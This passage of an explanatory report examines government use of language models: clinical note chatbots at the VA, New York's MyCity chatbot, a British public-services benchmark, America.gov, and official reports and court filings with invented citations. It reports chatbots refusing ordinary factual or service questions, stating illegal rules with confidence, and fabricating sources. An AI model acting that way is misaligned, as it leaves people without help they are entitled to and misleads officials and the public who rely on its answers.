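of which about 1,900 would be major. If the rate had been per note, the figures would have been about 150 and 65. The number of omissions depends on the length of the appointment instead. At the study's average of 110 transcript sentences, 10,000 notes would leave out about 38,000 relevant sentences, 6,400 of them major. If hallucinations were spread at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one and 17% would contain a major one. If they cluster, fewer notes are affected but each of those has more errors.

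These results are not an estimate for the VA. The researchers tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model may do considerably better. Their average also includes prompts they rejected, notes that clinicians wrote, and a test in which the model revised deliberately bad notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, so the inspectors chose a figure from the very bottom of that range.

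Results varied greatly with the prompt, even when the model was the same. The table shows four of the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, with results scaled up to 10,000 notes.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions in 25 notes | Major hallucinations in 10,000 notes | Major omissions in 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt, early version | 4 | 24 | 1,600 | 9,600 |
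| Model extracts a list of facts, then writes | 25 | 47 | 10,000 | 18,800 |
| Structured prompt with better style rules | 1 | 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Fixed form with detailed writing rules | 2 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Average of all 18 experiments | 4.7 | 15.9 | 1,900 | 6,400 |

The samples are small, so the scaled figures are rough. For example, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate as high as one affected note in nine. But the gap between 1 and 25 major hallucinations is too large to be chance. The worst of the four set-ups made the model extract the facts before writing, which sounds like a sensible precaution. A busy clinician who had the same idea would have had no way of knowing that it made the notes worse. VA clinicians were writing and sharing their own prompts, and the department had no process for finding out which ones were dangerous.

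Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians hallucinated slightly more often than the model but left out less. A chatbot with a well-tested prompt could therefore make patient records more accurate, which is a good reason both to use chatbots in hospitals and to test the prompts first.

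### Why an absence of reports could not show safety

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that the department shares with the Defense Health Agency, which provides health care for the military. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

That result could mean that the chatbots had never caused a problem, or that nobody was recording their part in problems. The reporting form had no category for AI. If a hallucinated dose in a note led to a patient getting the wrong amount of a drug, the person filing the report might well classify it as a medication error and never learn that a chatbot had written the note. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety acknowledged the difficulty, telling the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet." In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health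 Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but got no formal decision.

A rough calculation shows how easily errors could go unreported. If clinicians correct 95% of the 1,900 major hallucinations expected in 10,000 notes before filing them, 95 errors remain. If one in ten of those causes a problem that staff notice, there are nine or ten incidents. If only one in ten of the resulting reports mentions the chatbot, the expected number of reports about AI is slightly below one, and there is an almost 40% chance of none. All of these proportions except the starting rate are invented, but the result doesn't require unusual carelessness.

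If anything, the lack of mentions is a reason to doubt the reporting. The VA's inventory listed 215 high-impact AI uses. Even if many were still being developed, a reporting system that collects near misses as well as injuries might be expected to pick up an occasional harmless mistake.

Once a clinician had pasted a chatbot's text into a patient's file, the VA could not distinguish it from text that a person had written. If the VA had discovered that a popular prompt tended to leave out allergies, it could not have found the notes written with that prompt. Nor could it compare the accuracy of AI-written and human-written notes across its hospitals, which would have been the most direct way to learn whether the chatbots were helping.

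The people best placed to spot these gaps had little involvement. In January VA OIG described the department's health AI work as an informal collaboration between the chief AI officer and the acting director of its National AI Institute, which had three staff. The two officials had not coordinated with the patient safety centre before giving clinicians the chatbots. The centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office that oversees the institute.

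### The department's response

John Bartrum, the VA's under secretary for health, replied to the inspectors on 19 May 2026. He agreed to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chatbots, and to include AI risks in the department's patient safety programmes. He agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them. The VA plans to require pre-deployment performance tests, continued monitoring and training for each type of use. It set April 2027 as the target date for all three recommendations.

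That is 15 months after the inspectors' first warning. It is also a year after the April 2026 deadline for documenting safeguards, which the VA would have faced if it had labelled the chatbots high-impact when OMB issued its memo. Staff could still use both chatbots when the full review came out.

After the January warning, the VA added a patient safety representative to the committee that assesses AI in its health service. The patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system in its next update, and to teach staff to recognise and report errors involving AI. These steps should make future mistakes easier to count, but they provide no way to identify the notes that chatbots have already written.

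The new guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of the chatbots, which could undermine the rest of the plan, because a clinician who fears a penalty has a reason not to mention a chatbot in an incident report. The Joint Commission, which accredits the VA's hospitals, recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. The VA would probably learn more if it kept discipline separate from the reporting system.

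The officials most closely connected with the chatbots and the plan have since left. Worthington announced his departure in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026). FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure* reports that Bartrum resigned over the summer. John Figueroa took over as acting head of the health service within days.

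In September the VA was planning to expand the scribe gradually after successful pilots, and was seeking a department-wide contract in 2026 (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). Every clinician who switches to it for visit notes moves from an unmonitored tool to a monitored one. But the scribe does not replace the chatbots for summarising a patient's history, and on 19 November Bureaucracy Times still gave April 2027 as the target date for the chatbots' own safeguards.

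## Public-facing chatbots that misstate rules and entitlements

When a café owner asks a city chatbot whether she can keep part of her staff's tips, no official reads the answer before she does. Only she can catch an error, and she asked because she didn't know the rule. A doctor who drafts a note with a chatbot may spot a mistake, having been at the appointment. For more than two years, New York City ran a chatbot that took questions like the café owner's.

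### New York's MyCity chatbot

The chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, went online in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a large overhaul of the city's digital services. Mayor Eric Adams presented it as a way for business owners to get trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

In March 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that many answers from New York City's AI chatbot were wrong. According to the chatbot, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for the vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong. These are ordinary questions for a small business,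 and a few dozen test questions written by the city's lawyers would probably have exposed the problem before launch.

Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of the route planner MapQuest, which also made mistakes and got better with use. But the chatbot's mistakes can take longer to notice than a wrong turn, since an employer who wrongly keeps tips may find out only when the workers sue.

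The city also added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice and to check them against the official pages, even though the chatbot was meant to help business owners learn the rules. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The reporters tested only the chatbot's answers, so their work doesn't show how many people broke the law by following them.

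By 2025 the city had improved some of the chatbot's answers but also seemed to have narrowed the range of questions it would accept, The Markup found. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot then turned away questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying that it only covered New York City government topics. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one when the auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording puts people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

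The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts in its records instead of the larger number of questions asked. After correcting for this, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The chatbot was getting about 1,100 questions a month, so at those rates between 80 and 170 a month did not get an accurate answer.

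The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August, 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures satisfaction well, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and silent users may have given up.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at about half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the running costs are unclear. If people had used it throughout at the rate of summer 2025, the building cost alone would be roughly $20 a question. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's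 *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) shows that his government has not given up on the technology.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A chatbot that answers from official pages usually relies on retrieval, which fetches relevant text for the model to work from. Before launch, software splits the pages into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The agency can correct a page without retraining the model, and the chatbot can link to the page it used.

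Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely, but the café owner could still get a wrong answer about tips, or no answer. The official page may be out of date. It may use "gratuities" where she wrote "tips", and although a good search handles synonyms, the summer camp example shows how a trivial change of wording can matter. The software may have split the page so that the rule and its exception are in separate passages, and then retrieved only one of them. Even with the right passage, the model may misinterpret it or fill a gap from its training data, which covers the laws of many other places. A filter meant to keep the chatbot on topic may also block the question.

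These risks compound. If the page is correct 99% of the time, the search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time, the answer is right about 91% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97). A better model improves only the 97% rate for reading the passage correctly.

Some questions cannot be answered safely from any page of guidance, because the answer depends on something the user has not mentioned. An experienced adviser would ask about it, but a chatbot can do so only if its designers have planned for it, and a confident general answer looks more helpful than a question.

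### Testing models on British public services

Many people put their questions to a general chatbot instead of checking the government's website. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde et al., 2026), from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London, tests how well this works in Britain. The researchers used a model to write 22,066 questions and answers based on gov.uk, the British government's website, in the style of public forum posts. They tested 11 models, most of them on 7,355 of these questions but the four ChatGPT models on only 500. The models had no web search, so the results measure recall from training, not how a chatbot with retrieval would perform.

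To score an answer, a second model split it into separate claims and checked each against the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer contains *K* facts, and the model makes *N* claims, of which *S* are supported. Precision is *S*/*N*, recall is *S*/*K* (capped at 1), and the score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the expected answer has 8 facts and a model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86. The other three claims may be false, or true but missing from the expected answer, so a score of 0.86 does not mean that 14% of what the model wrote was wrong.

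| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions declined | Average extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every model's median score was higher than its average, which means that most answers were good and a minority were very poor. Someone who has had several excellent answers therefore has little reason to suspect the next one. The pattern is clearest in ChatGPT 5.2, whose average, median and spread are all close to what would result if about 15% of its answers scored near zero and the rest about 0.96. Some of those low scores may reflect a strict or mistaken judge, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the scoring.

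The Open Data Institute published examples of the errors:

- GPT-OSS-20B restricted Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died.
- Llama 3.1 8B invented a requirement for a court order before a parent could add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate.
- Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it is not available.
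- Qwen3-32B also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines the correct one.

The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 had the highest rate, at 1.37%, and the other rates were too low to distinguish from errors by the software that detected refusals. ChatGPT 5.2 declined one question in 500. Gov.uk had an answer to every question in the test, so these rates do not show how often the models should have declined. But if about 75 of ChatGPT 5.2's 500 answers did score near zero, a model that could detect when its answers were unreliable would have referred users to the official page for many of those questions.

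The Open Data Institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice on these questions. That is right for a benefits claim, as long as the model refuses the questions it would have got wrong, but MyCity's chatbot refused questions about rubbish collection. Shorter answers did not reliably help either. When the researchers added three sample answers to the prompt, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower.

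These results date from early 2026, and several of the models were small or already old. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that they came out shortly after the British government announced partnerships with Anthropic and Meta to build assistants for public services. Those assistants will presumably use newer models and search official pages, so they need separate testing.

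### America.gov's first days

President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information, on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, it promises "simple answers only from official government sources".

At first the chatbot's answers were consistent with that promise, even when the sources contradicted the president. It answered that fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. But Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election, the chatbot declined to answer "political questions". It gave the same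 response when asked whether Trump had been impeached, which is a matter of public record.

*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that around 9:15 the next morning, the chatbot refused to tell a reporter who had won in 2020 or where Barack Obama was born, but told her colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time her article appeared later that day, the chatbot was again giving her answers like the original ones. It had kept correcting other claims by Trump throughout. On the day it refused to discuss election fraud, it still contradicted his statement that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

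Explanations for why the answers changed are speculative. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings, though some headlines blamed the White House. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may be close to what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers may vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the chatbot's instructions might also be steering it towards what the president or his party wants.

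The refusals used similar wording on different subjects, which suggests that the chatbot had an instruction to avoid political commentary. The wording does not show who wrote the instruction or whether it was there from the start. A deliberate ban would explain the sudden change on launch day, but it would fit with the answers returning a day later only if somebody had reversed it. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. A published record of changes to the instructions would settle the question.

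The cause of the inconsistency matters less to someone who asks about a pension and gets an answer at nine o'clock but a refusal at ten. The government plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site from early 2027, including enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Trump has ordered agencies to help connect their services, but for now the site mostly just answers questions, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

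Another federal chatbot is easier to check. In October the Office of Personnel Management released a test version of a tool that answers questions about the federal workforce. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to turn each question into a database query, and users can see the exact query behind the answer, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). An expert can check whether the query matches the question. This works for counts and averages, but not for legal questions such as whether a café owner may keep tips, because they have no equivalent query.

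### Who pays when the chatbot is wrong

The best-known legal decision on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund, although it admitted the chatbot's words were misleading.

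The airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, Pinsent Masons reports. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, it found that the commercial relationship gave Air Canada a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, whether on a web page or from a chatbot. Customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. Business Law Today notes that Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

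The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a company that had replaced its call-centre staff with a language model.

At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner responsible for small businesses, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government could not risk losing people's trust. But a citizen misled by a government chatbot is usually in a weaker legal position than Moffatt was. Air Canada could pay him what its chatbot had promised, whereas an agency generally cannot pay a benefit that the law does not provide, however clear its advice was.

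The US Supreme Court ruled in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that wrong advice from an official could not entitle a person to money that Congress had not authorised. A retired navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. British courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but not normally when keeping it would break a statute.

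Someone prosecuted for following official advice has a better chance, because courts in the US and Canada may accept reasonable reliance on that advice as a defence. New York's warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice would have made it harder to argue that relying on them was reasonable. Even if the defence succeeded, the café owner's staff could still claim the tips she owed them.

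The law helps least when a chatbot wrongly tells people they do not qualify for something. Moffatt applied, got a refusal and had a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had told him. A carer who believed GPT-OSS-20B's account of Guardian's Allowance would never apply, so the carer would have no refusal to appeal and the agency's records would show no sign of the error.

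## Official reports and regulations drafted with language models

Officials may rely on a published report for years, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer reaches one person at a time. In 2025 and 2026, public bodies in Australia, the United States and South Africa published documents that cited works that did not exist. Over the same period, US officials planned to use language models to draft regulations, which, unlike reports, are binding.

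### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia automates penalties for jobseekers through an IT system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law and the department's policies. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

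Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Emails released by DEWR show that seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors found by a welfare academic. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither exists. An article credited to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Deloitte also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. It cited the article to support a design principle for the software, but Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Storyboard18 reports that Christopher Rudge identified the errors as hallucinations.

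The journalist soon found more errors, this time about a 2019 court case in which Deanna Amato had challenged an automated welfare debt. Deloitte had quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The judge's name was Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the quotation appears nowhere in it, according to a second set of emails from DEWR. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

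The department had checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July its staff sent Deloitte twelve corrections, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. This check could not have found an invented book, because there would be no link to test.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. DEWR had agreed to let the firm analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, for two small publishing jobs: to shorten a summary of the Amato case, then to "complete and format" the citations using a source list and a style guide. MyAssist ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already more than two years old.

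Completing a citation with a language model is riskier than formatting one, because a model without access to a library catalogue can only guess a missing detail such as the publisher. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, so a citation to a post may have become a citation to a book. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a later letter, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

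Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that nobody had told her department that generative AI was responsible. She wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte agreed to repay this amount, about 22% of the contract. In late September it sent a corrected report with a new note in the methods about the agreed code analysis. Its list of changes did not mention a similar note about the publishing jobs. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

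Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for findings about the software, which the firm could draw from the code, internal documents and interviews. It is less convincing for the legal discussion, where Deloitte had to rewrite its account of the Amato case. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) describes similar allegations that the firm's report for a Canadian province on a shortage of nurses and doctors cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

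### Two government documents with invented sources

On 22 May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission published an assessment of chronic illness in children. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said it rested on "gold-standard" science. Within a week, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the assessment's more than 500 sources did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the commission listed as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, said she had not written it.

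Officials did not admit to using AI for the MAHA report. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department. But *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) notes that some of the web addresses in the references contained a fragment of text that ChatGPT users had seen in its output. This is good circumstantial evidence that somebody copied references from ChatGPT, though not that ChatGPT wrote the argument.

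The corrected version shows which claims depended on the false sources. The commission had written that 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms, and a real survey report supported a figure of 21%. The original also estimated that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were "overprescribed". The correction dropped that estimate and said only that there was evidence of overprescription. It also weakened a claim linking drug advertisements to inappropriate requests from parents, saying instead that advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use. A health department spokesperson said the substance was unchanged, which is fair for the report's general argument but not for the asthma figure.

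South Africa's government was more open about a similar failure. On 10 April 2026 its communications department published a draft national AI policy that the Cabinet had approved. ITWeb reports that the news outlet News24 then found fictitious sources in it. An internal review confirmed the problem, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper (2026).

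Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The sources are confirmed to be false, but the use of AI is the minister's inference. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft mainly proposed new bodies to oversee AI, including a commission and an insurance fund. These proposals may not have depended on the fake sources, since a government can set up a commission without a journal article to justify it. Malatsi still thought the failure had damaged the credibility of the whole draft.

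### How models invent references and how to catch them

A language model without a search tool writes a reference as it writes any other text, by adding one likely fragment after another. References are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern of names, year, title, journal, volume and pages. If the title is about anxious adolescents, the likely names are those of people who study adolescent anxiety, and a likely journal is *JAMA Pediatrics*. The parts fit together even if no such paper was ever published. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models often invent a reference when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

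The result looks convincing because a busy reader judges a reference by its author, journal and format, which are the parts a model imitates best. Keyes does study mental health, so her name would reassure an editor who knows the field.

An invented reference is easy to catch, because anyone can search for the title or check the journal's table of contents. When the reporters searched for the exact title of one asthma paper cited in the MAHA report, the only result was the report itself.

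None of these checks catches a real source that the writer has misread. The commission cited a review of antidepressants to show that therapy alone works at least as well as medication, but Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that it had not included psychotherapy. A checker has to read and understand the paper to find that mistake. People misread papers too, so the mistake is not evidence of AI use.

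Checking that sources exist also takes much less time than checking what they say. The first version of the MAHA report had 522 footnotes, according to HealthDay (2026). At two minutes each, one person could check that every source exists in about 17 hours. At half an hour each, checking what the sources say would take 261 hours, or more than six working weeks. Spot checks are a poor substitute because invented references are rare. If seven of the 522 are invented, an editor who checks 20 at random has about a 76% chance of missing all seven.

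UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that even legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. They tested products from about 2024 and counted it as a hallucination when a tool cited a real case for something the case does not support.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best running count of invented references comes from the courts, where opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings, most often fake citations. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York case in which lawyers relied on decisions made up by ChatGPT.

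The totals below come from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
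| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew almost nineteenfold in under 17 months, and 1,492 of the latest cases are from the United States. Part of the growth comes from better detection. Judges and lawyers now know what to look for, readers send Charlotin cases he has missed, and he has built a program that checks references automatically. The database was growing no faster in mid-2026 than in the first half of the year. That could mean the problem has stopped accelerating, or that one researcher can process only about five cases a day. The database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed.

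Other trackers may overcount AI incidents. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied that AI had written the section containing them, and the court did not determine their source. *The Cat Anomaly #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a commercial tracker still listed the matter as an AI incident.

Government lawyers have made the same mistakes as private ones. In November 2026, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog found that two department lawyers had broken conduct rules by misusing AI and that one of them had made false statements to a court about it, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026).

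### When the law requires evidence

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which Kennedy runs, changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to require every recipient to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective. HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

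HHS cited seven studies in support. A lawyer for the groups that sued found that two did not exist and that three had not appeared in the journals HHS named. Those three resembled real articles by the same authors, but the real articles did not support the claims. One of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

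In August, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from applying the policy while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, he called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This was an inference, and HHS did not respond to a request for comment. Cooper found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons, partly because HHS had also left other conditions unexplained. K-12 Dive reports that he did not restore grants HHS had already cancelled, because he doubted that his court had the power to do so.

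The false sources mattered more here than in Deloitte's report, because HHS needed evidence that body literacy works and had little else to offer. Etzioni's account also implies that a model is prone to make up studies when asked for ones that support a policy nobody has evaluated.

### Plans to write and repeal regulations with AI

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) watched a demonstration of how to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica revealed the plan the following month, using meeting notes and interviews with six employees. DOT's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

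Officials' main argument for the plan was speed. A complex regulation can take years to write, and the hazard it addresses remains in the meantime. Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. The presenter of the demonstration said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He thought most of the explanatory text in DOT's documents was "word salad" anyway, and that staff could catch any hallucinations.

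One employee recalled that Gemini's sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself, the part that people would have to obey. Zerzan told colleagues, "We want good enough", and spoke of "flooding the zone". Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. A quick first draft would not shorten the rest of the process much, since White House review and public comment often take months.

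In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, DOGE staff claimed that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Agencies were to use DOGE's AI tool to list their own candidates for deletion by 1 September. Geek News Central (2025) reports that DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026.

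FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents on SweetREX, a tool that DOGE presented to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each HUD regulation, and staff would make the final decision. But DOGE's instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet, so a hurried reviewer who wrote nothing would have approved the deletion.

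Reporters could not identify any published rule that had come from either plan. DOT had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. DOGE claimed that HUD had used its tool for "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", but recording a decision in a spreadsheet does not itself repeal a regulation. In May 2026 a person familiar with the SweetREX documents told FedScoop that it was unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule with the tool.

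### What a model can do in rulemaking

A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final choice. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Department of Transportation for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequate reasons. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

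| Step | Work a model can help with | What the agency must be able to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding and summarising laws and studies | Its reading of the law, and evidence that exists and supports the rule |
| Proposal | Drafting background text and alternative wordings | Its choice of policy and the reasons for it |
| Public comments | Grouping duplicates and summarising arguments | Its answer to every significant objection |
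| Final rule | Editing and checking for inconsistent wording | Why it chose this rule over the alternatives |

The most developed proposal for dividing the work is *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay on a Harvard law journals site by a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact. It suggests managing a model like a junior employee whose work always needs review, and advises agencies not to use one where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check whether it fits every decision.

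Sorting public comments is a harder case. If a model leaves out an important objection, the agency may fail to answer it and a court may strike down the rule. Ascher suggests testing models on comments from past rulemakings, so that their output can be compared with the agency's own analysis. DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the review of 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4 hours. A single reader would have to read each comment in 1.3 seconds to finish in 36 hours, and a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. The real saving could therefore be larger than DOGE claimed, but a reviewer with 2.4 hours would have less than a tenth of a second per comment to check the result.

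Ascher also advises staff to ask for counterarguments, avoid prompts that contain the desired conclusion, and show reviewers the prompts. DOGE did the opposite by making elimination the default. Another suggestion is to ask the same question several times and trust the answers more if they agree.

The principle that would constrain DOGE most is that an agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to review. DOT had fewer people to do this review after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Even one hour of a lawyer's time on each of DOGE's 100,000 deletions would add up to about 50 years of full-time work. Ascher thinks models could help with a great deal of rulemaking, but concedes that reviewers may approve their output without reading it closely, even when they have the time.

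## Customer service and quality staff replaced by AI, then rehired

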